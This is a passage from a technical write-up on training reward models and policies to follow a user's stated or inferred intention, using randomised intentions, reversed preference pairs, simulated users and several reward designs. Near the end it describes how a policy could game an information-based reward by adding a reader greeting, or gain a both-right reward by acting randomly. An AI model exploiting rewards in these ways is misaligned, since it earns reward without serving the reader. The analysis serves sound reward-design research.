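When the match was perfect in training, all three models scored below 55% on mismatched cases, and the two more elaborate designs did slightly worse than the base model. The scores probably stayed above 50% because the more helpful response is sometimes also the more harmless one. When 10% of the training cases broke the pattern, the adversarial model gained 5.4 points, the multi-head model 2.5 and the base model 1.0. A better architecture therefore learned more from these exceptions, but it could not compensate for training data that had none.

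Balancing the data raised the adversarial model's accuracy from about 61% to 65% on an equal mix of matched and mismatched cases. On matched cases alone, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 66.3%, so a developer who tested only those would conclude that balancing did harm. The absolute accuracies are low, and they come from small networks and partly synthetic labels, so they are a poor guide to what a large reward model would achieve. The experiment also made the task easier by supplying the user's objective, which ordinary preference data doesn't include.

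### Drawing the intention at random

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that developers should collect data through targeted interventions instead of relying on whatever users happen to provide. For intentions, the simplest intervention is a coin toss. The developer takes a set of reports and requests that don't yet specify a reader, tosses a coin for each one, and names either the auditor or the public as the reader, depending on the result. The toss is unrelated to spreadsheets, length or the client's profession, so none of these can confound the effect, even if the developer didn't record them. Each request also has a 50% chance of getting each reader, which guarantees overlap between intentions and prompts.

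The responses must overlap across intentions too. If the developer samples them from a model that has already read the intention, most summaries for auditors will contain figures, and the grader will rarely have to choose between a summary with figures and one without. It is safer to write both kinds for every report and use the same two summaries for both readers.

If the developer varies anything else, such as the language or length of the request, they need to pair each version with both readers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study that used Chinese prompts to simulate Chinese participants and English prompts to simulate Americans. Any difference between the two groups could have come from the culture or the language, and separating these effects would have required all four combinations of culture and language.

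The developer should then check the finished cases, because templates and editing can bring a correlation back. Counting how often each combination occurs will catch obvious gaps. A broader check is to test how accurately a classifier can guess the intention from a case's other features. D'Amour and colleagues prove that this accuracy cannot exceed 1 − η if every case has a probability of at least η of receiving each intention, given those features.

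The developer can delete the words that indicate the intended reader, train a classifier to predict the reader from the rest of each case, including the responses, and test it on new cases. If a fair coin chose the reader and nothing else reveals the choice, accuracy on 2,000 test cases should be between about 48% and 52%. An accuracy of 80% would mean that η is at most 0.2 and that something else reveals the reader, perhaps a greeting that appears only in public notices. A result near 50% is less conclusive, since the classifier may be too weak to find such a clue.

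Finally, the developer should log each assignment and its probability, and give the intention to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences people's choices but is not given to the reward model. In their example, an admissions assistant has mostly wealthy customers and learns to say less about grants for low-income students. Hiding an intention assigned by a fair coin would be just as damaging, because each summary would win half of its comparisons and the reward model would learn that the two are equally good.

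The developer can also use the log to test whether the intention affects behaviour at all. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) describes such a test for surveys that randomise several attributes at once. To apply it here, the developer keeps the model's responses fixed, redraws the intentions thousands of times with the original probabilities, and computes the difference in behaviour for each redraw. If only 1% of the redraws give a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test needs no assumptions about how the model produces its responses.

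### What randomising cannot fix

Some combinations make no sense, such as a doctor whose education ended in fourth grade. To compare doctors fairly with other professions, *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) drops profiles with a fourth-grade education from every profession. The same rule applies to a covering letter that begins "Enclosed for your statutory audit", which cannot sensibly introduce a public notice. If the developer deletes only the public version, such letters will occur only with auditors, and the confounding returns. Deleting both versions removes the confounding, but the measured effect then applies only to the kinds of request that remain.

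Random assignment also can't correct a wrong guess about what a real person wanted, which matters when a developer infers latent intentions from logs. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o, now an old model, each participant's demographics, written values and the four conversations they had just had. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite of the four models 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o's average ranking of the models almost matched the human one, so an accurate average can hide many wrong guesses about individuals.

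Wrong guesses make a model look less sensitive to the intention than it is. If the two intentions are equally common and a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random, then

measured S = (1 − 2e) × true S.

If 20% of labels are wrong, a policy that follows every intention perfectly would have a measured S of only 0.6. In training, it would lose reward in one case out of five for serving the actual reader.

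Changing the intention can change other things the model assumes. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) shows that this happens to people. Survey participants who read that a country is a democracy also change their beliefs about where it is, so randomising the label doesn't isolate the effect of democracy. A model that reads "for the auditor" may assume a formal style, a deadline or a dispute over money.

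Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found the same thing when they asked GPT-4o-mini to act as a shopper and varied the prices of 40 products. Raising a product's price also raised the model's estimates of what the shopper had paid last time and what rival products cost. As the price went up, simulated demand first rose and then fell, whereas real people bought less.

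The developer could specify the other details, but Dafoe and colleagues found that doing so corrects beliefs only about those details and closely related ones. Specifying a detail can also give it too much weight. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost the same as the rival or less, and never if it cost more.

Explaining that the price was random worked better, cutting GPT-4o-mini's average error in predicting purchase rates from 0.532 to 0.397. But in training, a policy might learn to follow the intention only when a prompt includes such an explanation, and real requests don't include one. Dafoe and colleagues put the chance event into the story, which tended to even out all the background beliefs but raised other issues. For the inspection report, the request could mention that the office sends reports to the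 auditor and the noticeboard in alternate weeks.

Whether to remove these associated changes depends on which effect the developer wants to identify. In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) argues that researchers studying discrimination can hold associated traits fixed or let them vary with race as they do in society, and that both approaches measure causal effects. In a reanalysis of a campaign experiment, Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates when the associated traits varied, but showed no preference for them when the traits were fixed. A formal tone could likewise be part of writing for an auditor. The developer should decide whether it is before building the cases, because that decision determines whether a policy's greater formality for auditors counts as following the intention or as a side effect.

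The developer uses the same coin toss to set what the principal wants and what the grader rewards, so randomising the intention cannot show whether a policy follows the principal or the grader.

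## Building training cases for stated and unstated intentions

To build a training case for a stated intention, someone has to write two contexts for the same prompt that call for different responses. A coin toss can decide which intention goes into the case. Pitis and colleagues created thousands of these context pairs for their Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) datasets, which supplied the reversed pairs for their test of GPT-4 Turbo.

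### One prompt and two contexts

One RPR prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Of its two responses, one proposes an essay about vitamins, fibre and the dish's origins in 1960s Canada, and the other proposes an essay about sales, menus and supply chains. The first is better if the context asks for nutritional facts and history, and the second is better if it asks about the effect on the food industry.

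Each context has two versions. A *criterion* states the intention outright in a short sentence that names what matters. A *scenario* describes the person's situation, such as a student writing for a nutrition class or preparing for a business studies competition. The model must infer what that person would value, so scenarios fall somewhere between stated and latent intentions.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote almost all of the text in the training cases. The researchers took prompts from UltraFeedback and removed those with a single correct answer, which left 42,000. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo proposed two criteria and wrote a response to suit each one. The researchers told it to avoid direct opposites, such as brevity and detail, and to make both responses good, so that neither would win on general quality. GPT-4 Turbo then reviewed the proposals, after being warned that most would be invalid, and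 about 32,000 items remained. Next it wrote a scenario of at most 100 words for each criterion, without mentioning the criterion, and reviewed those too. If one half of a pair failed, the researchers discarded both halves to avoid the confounding that deleting only one would cause.

They ended up with 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, or over 20,000 combinations of prompt, context and preference. To check the labels, they judged 100 cases of each version themselves without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% of them for criteria and 95% for scenarios. The table shows how often several models chose the right response.

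| Judge | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 49.4% | 85.0% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0–50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on RPR | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

The design explains the scores without context. Each response is better under one of the two contexts, so a model that can't see the context can only guess which to prefer, however well it recognises good writing.

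All of the models did better with criteria than with scenarios. GPT-4 Turbo's score dropped by 15 points with scenarios, even though it had written them. Some of that drop may come from the scoring method, because GPT-4 Turbo rated each response separately on a scale of 1 to 10 and the researchers broke ties at random. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, breaking them at random could have lowered its score by up to 10 points.

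The fine-tuned model was trained on one randomly chosen context per training pair in each version, plus 13,333 ordinary comparisons. Its 96.2% score is probably due partly to learning patterns in GPT-4 Turbo's output, because the same process produced the training and test cases. *Multifaceted Bench*, a dataset from another group whose contexts are standing instructions to the model, is a better test of what it learned. Fine-tuning on RPR raised accuracy on that dataset from 67.9% to 78.7%, while fine-tuning on 40,000 other examples whose criteria seldom reversed the preference lowered it to 64.1%. The two training sets differ in other ways too, but this is fairly good evidence that models learn to use the context when they can't do well without it.

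The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct mostly ignored an instruction to rate bad responses higher when it judged ordinary chats. It also ignored the instruction on Preference Bench, a set of comparisons where context rarely matters, agreeing with the original labels 88.3% of the time without the instruction and 86.5% of the time with it. Prometheus-2, a model trained specifically to apply criteria, still agreed 71.1% of the time when given the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo and the model fine-tuned on RPR did much better, agreeing only 30.9% and 29.3% of the time. But in ordinary chats, the fine-tuned model agreed with people's choices 51.8% of the time, when it should have disagreed with most of them. It had apparently learned to look for the qualities that a context names, but was less able to follow a context that reversed the usual standard.

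### How newer models do

All of these models are now old. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on a related task. The assistant has a stored preference of the user's that is still valid, and the user makes a request in two different situations. The preference should guide the answer in only one of them. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. If their wristband has plenty of credit, the assistant should recommend a pour-over, but if it has only enough for the self-serve urn, the assistant should recommend the urn coffee.

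There are 1,227 such pairs, and a model succeeds on a pair only if it gets both situations right. When the models chose among four written replies, their success rates ranged from 23.6% (Grok 4.6) to 66.4% (Claude Opus 5), compared with 12.5% for choosing at random. When they wrote their own answers, success rates fell to between 3.6% and 18.3%. They usually failed by following the preference in both situations, which happened in 71% to 92% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both coffee situations, but when it wrote its own answer for the user with little credit, it advised them to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

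The success rates for written answers are probably too low. Another language model judged the answers, and it counted even implicit reliance on the preference as a failure when the preference should not have applied. Lu and colleagues also left out pairs with an answer that covered both possibilities without committing to one. But ambiguous situations don't explain the low rates, because even on the pairs where a model had chosen the right replies, it followed the preference in both written answers at least 71.8% of the time. A stricter prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's success from 17.9% to 26.8%. So a developer who trains and tests only on a choice between fixed responses may badly overestimate how well the model follows intentions when it writes.

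Recent results for models as judges are also modest. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can pick the response that suits a particular user, and the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. Models that don't see the user's profile still score above chance on this benchmark because personal and general preferences partly coincide, an advantage that reversed pairs remove.

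### Checking that a pair is valid

A pair of training cases is useful only if the principal's intention is the sole difference between them, that difference changes the best response, and no superficial clue reveals the answer.

The simplest way to keep everything else equal is to store the shared material once and insert only the context. For the inspection report, both cases would use the same file for the report, the request and the two summaries. The contexts need closer reading, since it is easy to add extra details when writing a scenario. In the pizza example, the nutrition student's instructor has rigorous standards, which might favour a more careful essay on any subject. A developer can ask a reader to list every difference between the two contexts, and then remove the ones that the intention doesn't need.

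To check that the best response depends on the context, the developer can show judges each context separately, without saying which response is intended, and keep the pair only if they prefer the intended response both times. If the context makes no difference, a consistent judge will choose the same response twice and the pair will fail. A judge who guesses will pass the pair a quarter of the time, but three who guess independently will all pass it less than 2% of the time. Bad pairs cause training to penalise correct responses. If the auditor and the public would both want the figures in 20% of the pairs, a policy that always gives readers what they want will have a measured sensitivity of only 0.8.

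Judges can also prefer the intended response for the wrong reason. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) has one judge score responses with the criterion and another score them without it. Suppose a judge who knows that the reader is an auditor gives the summary with figures 8 points and the other summary 5. If a judge who doesn't know the reader gives the same scores, the preference comes from general quality, not the reader's needs. The method makes this comparison for a group of responses, to see whether the criterion matters in that context, and for each pair, to see whether it explains which response is preferred. Both comparisons are necessary because a criterion can matter in general without explaining a particular pair.

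Clues in the responses are fairly easy to catch. Lu and colleagues showed a model only the request and the four replies, and dropped the pair if the model chose the reply that followed the preference in at least two of three trials. Three trials make this a rough filter. A pair with no clue would be dropped about 16% of the time if the model chose at random. A pair whose clue made the model choose that reply half the time would still be kept 50% of the time. In RPR, the responses alone don't show which one is right, because each is right once.

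Clues that connect the context to a response are harder to avoid. In the pizza example, the criterion about nutrition contains the word "nutritional", and so does the matching response. The criterion about the industry and its response share the word "economic". A program that counted shared words could solve this pair without understanding either context. The developer should run such a program on the whole dataset to see how many pairs it solves.

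A stated intention has to contain some words that state it, so the developer can't remove every clue but can write cases in which the most obvious one suggests the wrong reader. "The auditor has signed off, so now shorten this for the noticeboard" mentions an auditor but calls for a summary without figures. "Residents have seen the notice, so now shorten this for the audit file" mentions the public but calls for the figures. With enough such cases, a policy has to infer who the reader is. Lu and colleagues used automatic rules to screen out explicit cues and a model to check that each situation required some inference. Two people then checked 200 pairs from a revised version of the data and agreed 99.25% of the time on whether the preference applied.

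### Separating two kinds of error

When the intention is latent, a grader can misjudge the reader's needs or misjudge who the reader is. The derivation of Pitis and colleagues' bound, which keeps these errors apart, takes only a few lines. Write pᵢ for the probability of intention i given the prompt and Δᵢ for the advantage of one response over another under that intention, with hats for the grader's estimates as before. The true advantage given only the prompt is Σ pᵢΔᵢ and the grader's estimate is Σ p̂ᵢΔ̂ᵢ. Adding and subtracting Σ pᵢΔ̂ᵢ gives

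Σ pᵢΔᵢ − Σ p̂ᵢΔ̂ᵢ = Σ pᵢ(Δᵢ − Δ̂ᵢ) + Σ Δ̂ᵢ(pᵢ − p̂ᵢ).

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes of its terms, so adding the sizes of the terms on the right gives the bound.

In the earlier example, 95% of bare requests to "shorten this" came from auditors' clients, and the true advantage of keeping the figures was 0.90. A grader estimates the advantage as 0.8 for an auditor (instead of 1) and −0.6 for the public (instead of −1), and the share of auditors as 70%. Its overall estimate is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.38, which is 0.52 too low. In the bound, misjudging the readers' needs contributes 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.21, and misjudging who the reader is contributes 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35. The total, 0.56, is slightly more than the real error because some of the mistakes cancel out. This developer would gain more from better evidence about who the reader is than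 from better judgements of summaries.

If there is one true intention c and the grader settles on a single guess g, the bound becomes

total error ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_g|.

A wrong guess therefore does not matter if it leads to the same judgement. For example, a grader that mistakes an external auditor for an internal one will still prefer the summary with figures.

The formula assumes that the grader has probabilities over intentions, which ordinary preference training never learns explicitly. It also doesn't specify how detailed the contexts should be. With no context, the grader has nothing to infer, but must judge responses using only an ambiguous prompt. If the context were "the preferred response is this one", judging would be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as writing the response.

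An experiment on people's choices between two responses in ordinary chats shows how much inferring the right criterion can matter. GPT-4 guessed a criterion for each chat, either from the prompt and the two responses alone or with the person's choice revealed. The model fine-tuned on RPR agreed with people 77.2% of the time without a criterion, 78.1% with a criterion guessed without seeing the choice, and 90.9% with one guessed after seeing it. The last figure is unrealistic because the criterion leaks information about the answer. Still, the model could use an accurate criterion, while one guessed without seeing the choice barely improved agreement.

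### Inferring a profile from past choices

A person's past choices can help a model guess what they want. Pitis and colleagues created five user profiles, each describing what someone values in a response, and had GPT-4 Turbo label the RPR test set as each user would. They then had GPT-4 Turbo write a profile from a few of a user's choices on other prompts, and gave that profile to their fine-tuned reward model.

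| User | No profile | From 2 choices | From 8 | From 32 | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.649 | 0.684 | 0.667 | 0.788 | 0.808 |
| 2 | 0.780 | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.892 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.555 | 0.669 | 0.764 | 0.815 |
| 4 | 0.370 | 0.512 | 0.678 | 0.759 | 0.801 |
| 5 | 0.530 | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.605 | 0.672 |
| Average of the five | 0.528 | 0.637 | 0.696 | 0.762 | 0.803 |

A profile inferred from 32 choices gave about 85% of the improvement that the true profile gave. The gains were largest for users 3 and 4, whose tastes conflicted with the model's defaults, and small for user 5. A better profile could add only 4.1 percentage points to mean accuracy, since even with the true profile 19.7% of the judgements were wrong. For these users, more of the remaining error came from applying the profile than from inferring it. Some of that error may be noise in the labels, since GPT-4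 Turbo played the users, and real people may be less consistent.

A profile also describes what someone usually wants, which may differ from what they want today. A client who has sent 32 reports to auditors may be writing a public notice this time. In *IntPro*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to infer the user's intention from the current situation or to search the user's history first. The agent did better when it could decide whether to search than when it always or never searched. Training data should therefore include pairs with the same history and different current situations, as in *PairPref*, as well as pairs with the same request and different histories.

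### Reversing a person's past choices

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, used reversed histories to test whether reward models learn anything from a user's choices. They put four of the user's past comparisons in the model's prompt, with each response labelled as chosen or rejected. They then swapped some or all of the labels without changing the responses. They kept a swap only if every simulated user consistent with the new history would prefer the other response in the comparison the model had to predict. The *flip rate* is how often a prediction that was correct for the original history changes after such a swap.

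The flip rate averaged only 14.05% for models that read the history in their prompts. Telling the model to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. The rate rose from 6.83% to 8.98% on one dataset but fell from 20.82% to 8.17% on another.

The models still made some use of the histories. On the dataset with two types of user, a small Qwen model scored 48.44% on its training cases without histories and 97.06% with them. Wang and colleagues suspect that models like this one rely on shortcuts, such as which questions appear in the history. Accuracy on new cases was only 53.33%, so the model may largely have memorised which history went with which answer.

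Their alternative turns each past comparison into a small change in the model's weights that raises the scores of responses similar to the chosen one and lowers the scores of those similar to the rejected one. If one response leads another by M without any history, and the history adds d, the lead becomes M + d. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified one-layer model, reversing all the labels changes the lead to M − d. A prediction that was originally correct therefore flips unless the model already favoured that response by more than d. The flip rate averaged 77.81%, and accuracy on new cases with two types of user rose to 75.40%. Accuracy was lower, at 61% to 65%, on the two datasets with more varied users.

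The test involved simulated users and models of about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. A model with 53% accuracy is barely using anyone's preferences, so a low flip rate is expected, and much larger models could behave differently. But the test is easy to run, and a developer could use it on any grader that reads a user's history. It would also help to shuffle the order of the past comparisons. A grader that changes its prediction after a shuffle is unstable, so its flips after a swap are weaker evidence that it uses the user's preferences.

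### Simulated users with a hidden intention

Sometimes neither the request nor the history reveals the intention. Suppose two training cases contain only the same report and the words "shorten this", but one rewards keeping the figures and the other rewards dropping them. The policy can't learn to satisfy both, because its input is identical in each. It needs to be able to ask the user about the figures. In training, the user is often simulated by a language model whose instructions include the intention.

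Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentRL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to ask questions before an AI research agent starts on a long report. They deleted the explicit constraints from 50 detailed research tasks, leaving a vague request and a list of hidden aims for each. They added aims from the rubric for scoring the final report, choosing requirements that depend on the user's interests and can't be settled by searching the web. They then arranged possible questions in a graph, where some questions make sense only after others have been answered. By following different answers through the graph, they produced 371 lists of aims and 2,347 turns of dialogue, in which the same vague request appears with different intentions behind it.

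One stage of training used these prepared dialogues. The model received a higher reward for asking a question close in meaning to an aim the dialogue should uncover next, and for asking one thing at a time. Another stage added conversations between the partly trained model and a simulated user, with penalties for repeated or irrelevant questions.

After training, 36.4% of the model's questions matched a hidden aim and its questions uncovered 27.5% of the aims, compared with 21.1% and 18.5% for the best alternative method. Without the conversations with the simulated user, the model scored just as well on the prepared dialogues, but in live conversations only 22.9% of its questions matched and it uncovered 20.3% of the aims. With three questions, the model uncovered 14.2% of the aims. Asking more questions helped, but going from nine to twelve added little and made the reports slightly worse.

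Reports improved too. OpenAI's research agent scored 36.6 without clarification, 40.3 with its own clarifying questions, and 44.9 with the trained model's questions. But the simulated users' aims came partly from the rubric used to score these reports, so a good question could reveal part of the marking scheme. On a benchmark with authentic user profiles, the agent's personalisation score rose from 5.29 to 6.10 with the trained model's questions, only slightly above the 5.99 it scored with its own.

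Another approach trains a model to anticipate objections. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter assistant write a draft, predict the user's reply and revise the draft if the predicted reply was unfavourable. It could revise up to three times before showing the user a draft. The simulated user had information that the assistant lacked, such as unstated requirements. After each conversation, the researchers also asked the simulated user how it would have replied to the drafts it never saw. They trained the assistant to predict both these replies and the ones from the conversation, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on the task. If a draft of the inspection report left out the totals, the client would probably complain that the auditor couldn't check it. The assistant could learn to expect this complaint and restore the totals.

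The full method solved 79.6% of mathematics problems, compared with 77.8% for the same procedure without training on replies and 74.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The gain from training on replies is within the margin of error in mathematics and coding, but it appeared in all six comparisons across three kinds of task. This training also reduced the number of replies users had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing.

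Zeng and colleagues point out that prediction can't replace asking when only the user has the information. The trained assistant asked questions in about a third of its turns on writing tasks, but almost never in mathematics or coding, where the request was fairly complete. Rewarding it for varying its actions made it ask more questions and lowered its scores.

### How far simulated users stand in for people

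Simulated users are useful for building training cases because the developer chooses the user's intention and therefore knows it, but they express that intention less realistically than people do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform in style, and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. AI agents succeeded more often with simulators than with people, and the simulators gave more positive feedback. More capable models were not reliably more realistic simulators.

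Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how the choice of simulated user affects training. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users, each with a goal hidden from the assistant. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn. An assistant trained with a language model role-playing a user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so people saw no improvement. One trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58.1%.

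The assistant trained with the role-played simulator improved from 68.5 to 88.5 on a 100-point scale when tested with that same simulator. With the simulator based on real messages, it scored 72.9, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. A developer who tests only with the simulator used in training would miss this gap.

Both *IntentRL* and *Collaborative Theory of Mind* rely on role-playing simulators. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* even bases its rule for deciding whether a predicted reply is favourable on phrases that are common in the simulator's replies. Zeng and colleagues name a study with human users as the most important next step. The result from Suh and colleagues is a good reason not to treat gains with a simulated user as gains with real ones. It doesn't show that these methods would fail with people, since it concerns one small assistant and general preferences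 between responses.

Real messages help even in small amounts. In automatic tests on real users' tasks, the assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Starting the simulated conversations with real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and adding varied personalities raised it to 61.3%. The assistant won 68.4% of the time when it trained with a simulator that had been trained on real messages, and 75.0% with a larger version of that simulator. Using a larger role-playing model brought no significant gain. For the inspection report, a developer could choose the reader at random, have a simulator trained on real clients' messages write the client's side of the conversation, and test the policy with a different simulator before trying it with people.

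## Turning paired cases into a reward

Once the cases exist, the developer has to decide which behaviour to reward. Suppose the policy keeps the figures with probability p when the reader is the auditor and q when it is the public. The intention sensitivity S is then p − q. The developer can score each response against the intention in its own case, reward only pairs in which both responses are right, or base the reward on how much the responses reveal about the intention.

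### Scoring each case by its own intention

The simplest reward is 1 for keeping the figures when the reader is the auditor, 1 for dropping them when the reader is the public, and 0 otherwise. If a share w of the cases has the auditor as the reader, the expected reward is

wp + (1 − w)(1 − q).

When 95% of the cases are for auditors, lowering q by 0.1 raises this reward by only 0.005. When the two readers are equally common, the same improvement raises it by 0.05, and the formula becomes

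1/2 + (p − q)/2 = (1 + S)/2.

Balanced assignment therefore rewards sensitivity even if the developer scores every case separately. A policy that ignores the reader earns 0.5 whatever it does, so a policy has to tell the readers apart to earn more.

*From Correctness to Preference* (2026) gives a more general formula for what a policy gains by adapting to users who disagree. Let z be the probability that a given kind of user prefers one response to another. The best policy that ignores the user earns max(E[z], 1 − E[z]), and the best policy that adapts earns E[max(z, 1 − z)]. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 95% of people writing for auditors prefer the summary with figures, and 12% of people writing public notices do. Adapting then raises the expected reward by 0.38 if the two groups are equally common, but by only 0.038 if 95% of the cases are for auditors.

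Most qualities of a summary other than its figures matter to both readers. *MetaRubric* (2026) pairs each prompt with a copy that changes one relevant fact, such as a person's age, and scores each version against its own list of criteria. Labels mark which criteria stay the same and which change. For the inspection report, both lists could require accuracy and brevity, while the criterion about figures would reverse.

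Balancing skews the policy's estimates when the intention is latent, because the policy also learns from the training data how common each intention is. Suppose clients attach a noticeboard template nine times as often when they are writing for the public. If 5% of real requests are for the public, a request with the template has about a 32% chance of being for the public, so the policy should keep the figures. A policy trained on equal numbers of public and non-public requests would put the chance at 90% and drop the figures. It is therefore safer to balance the cases that state the reader and to keep realistic proportions in the cases that only hint at the reader.

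### Paying only when both responses are right

A stricter reward pays 1 only if the policy keeps the figures for the auditor and also drops them for the public, given the same report. The *PairPref* benchmark scores models this way. The policy writes the two summaries separately, so the expected reward is the product of the two success rates:

p(1 − q).

A policy that always keeps the figures now earns 0 instead of 0.5. One that tosses a coin earns 0.25, and one that tracks the intention perfectly earns 1.

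This reward favours policies that serve both readers equally well. Two models in an earlier example had the same sensitivity of 0.14. The one that kept the figures 90% of the time for the auditor and 76% for the public earns 0.90 × 0.24 ≈ 0.22, while the one with rates of 57% and 43% earns 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.32. But a coin toss, which has no sensitivity, earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, more than the first model. A policy could therefore raise its reward early in training by acting more randomly. Only an average above 0.25 shows that a policy responds to the reader.

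All-or-nothing rewards can also be too rare to learn from. *MT-EditFlow* (2026) trained an image-editing model on sequences of three edits. If each edit succeeds with probability s, all three succeed with probability s³. Rewarding the model only when all three succeeded made it worse. Averaging the three results worked better, and scoring each edit from 1 to 5 worked best. The problem is milder with pairs, but a policy that gets each response right 30% of the time would still earn a reward for only 9% of pairs.

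### Rewarding information about the intention

*Conditional mutual information* measures how much two variables tell us about each other once we know a third. *InfoPO* (2025) describes it as the average information they share, excluding the influence of the third. Here the two variables are the intention and the response, and the third is the prompt. If the readers are equally common and we look only at whether the summary keeps the figures, the information is

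I = H((p + q)/2) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2,

where H(z) = −z log₂ z − (1 − z) log₂(1 − z).

H(z) is the uncertainty about an event with probability z. It is 1 bit when z is one half and 0 when the outcome is certain. The formula takes the uncertainty about the figures when we don't know the reader and subtracts the uncertainty that remains when we do. The table compares this measure with the other two rewards, assuming equal numbers of each kind of reader.

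| Policy | p | q | Own intention | Both right | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the figures | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Usually keeps the figures | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.026 |
| Serves both readers equally | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.014 |
| Tracks the intention | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does the opposite | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

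Unlike the both-right reward, a reward based on information gives nothing to a policy that tosses a coin. But it gives a full bit to a policy that does the opposite of what each reader needs. The developer would also normally measure information over the whole response, so a policy can earn the full bit by opening with "Dear auditor" or "Dear resident" and including the figures in both cases.

The measure therefore has to be tied to the right responses, for example by adding it, with a weight β, to a reward for correctness. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) does this to encourage varied reasoning. It trains a set of prefixes for a language model and adds a bonus to the reward for correct answers if a classifier can tell which prefix produced a response. Suppose a developer adds β times the information to the balanced own-intention reward for the inspection report. A policy that ignores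 the reader and always keeps the figures earns 0.5, and one that always does the opposite of what the reader intends earns β, so β has to be below 0.5 for the second policy to score worse. Even with a smaller β, the policy can still collect the bonus with a greeting.

### SAMI and the limits of information without a grader

An information reward is more attractive when nobody has labelled the right responses. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAMI, a method for teaching models to follow written principles. A language model writes principles and their opposites, such as being concise and being long-winded, which the researchers combine into short "constitutions". The model in training then answers the same query under each constitution, and the researchers compute how probable each answer would have been under the other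 constitutions.

For an answer y_j to query x, written under constitution c_j, the score is

log [ π(y_j | x, c_j) / average over k of π(y_j | x, c_k) ].

The average of these scores is a lower bound on the conditional mutual information. With two constitutions, an answer that is three times as probable under its own constitution as under the other scores log₂(1.5) ≈ 0.58 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit. SAMI also makes the reverse comparison, testing whether a constitution makes its own answer more probable than the other answers.

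After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model beat its original version in 66% of comparisons on helpfulness queries and 77% on harmlessness queries, with GPT-4 judging which answer fitted the principles better. It also slightly beat Mistral's own instruction-trained version, winning 54% and 57% of comparisons. In a test with more varied principles, such as "talk like a pirate", the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on 15 principles and won up to 67% of comparisons on five new ones. That test mixed principles with their opposites at random, so it is better evidence of sensitivity to the principles than the tests where the desired principles never changed.

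The score does not specify which answer is right for which constitution, so SAMI needs an original model that already has at least a weak tendency to follow the principles, which it can then strengthen. A model that tended to do the opposite would presumably become more consistent at that. Fränken and colleagues also had to limit training to between two and twelve updates per round, because the model could otherwise start to produce gibberish.

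*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (Govande, 2024) compared SAMI with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. SAMI won 57.5% of comparisons on following principles. When the judge ignored the principles and chose the better response, the methods were about equal. On school mathematics, SAMI improved accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, while ordinary fine-tuning on good examples improved it by 3.2. An information reward does not measure which differences matter. Govande suggests that SAMI gave equal weight to "write in LaTeX" and "think step by step", although only the second helps much with mathematics.

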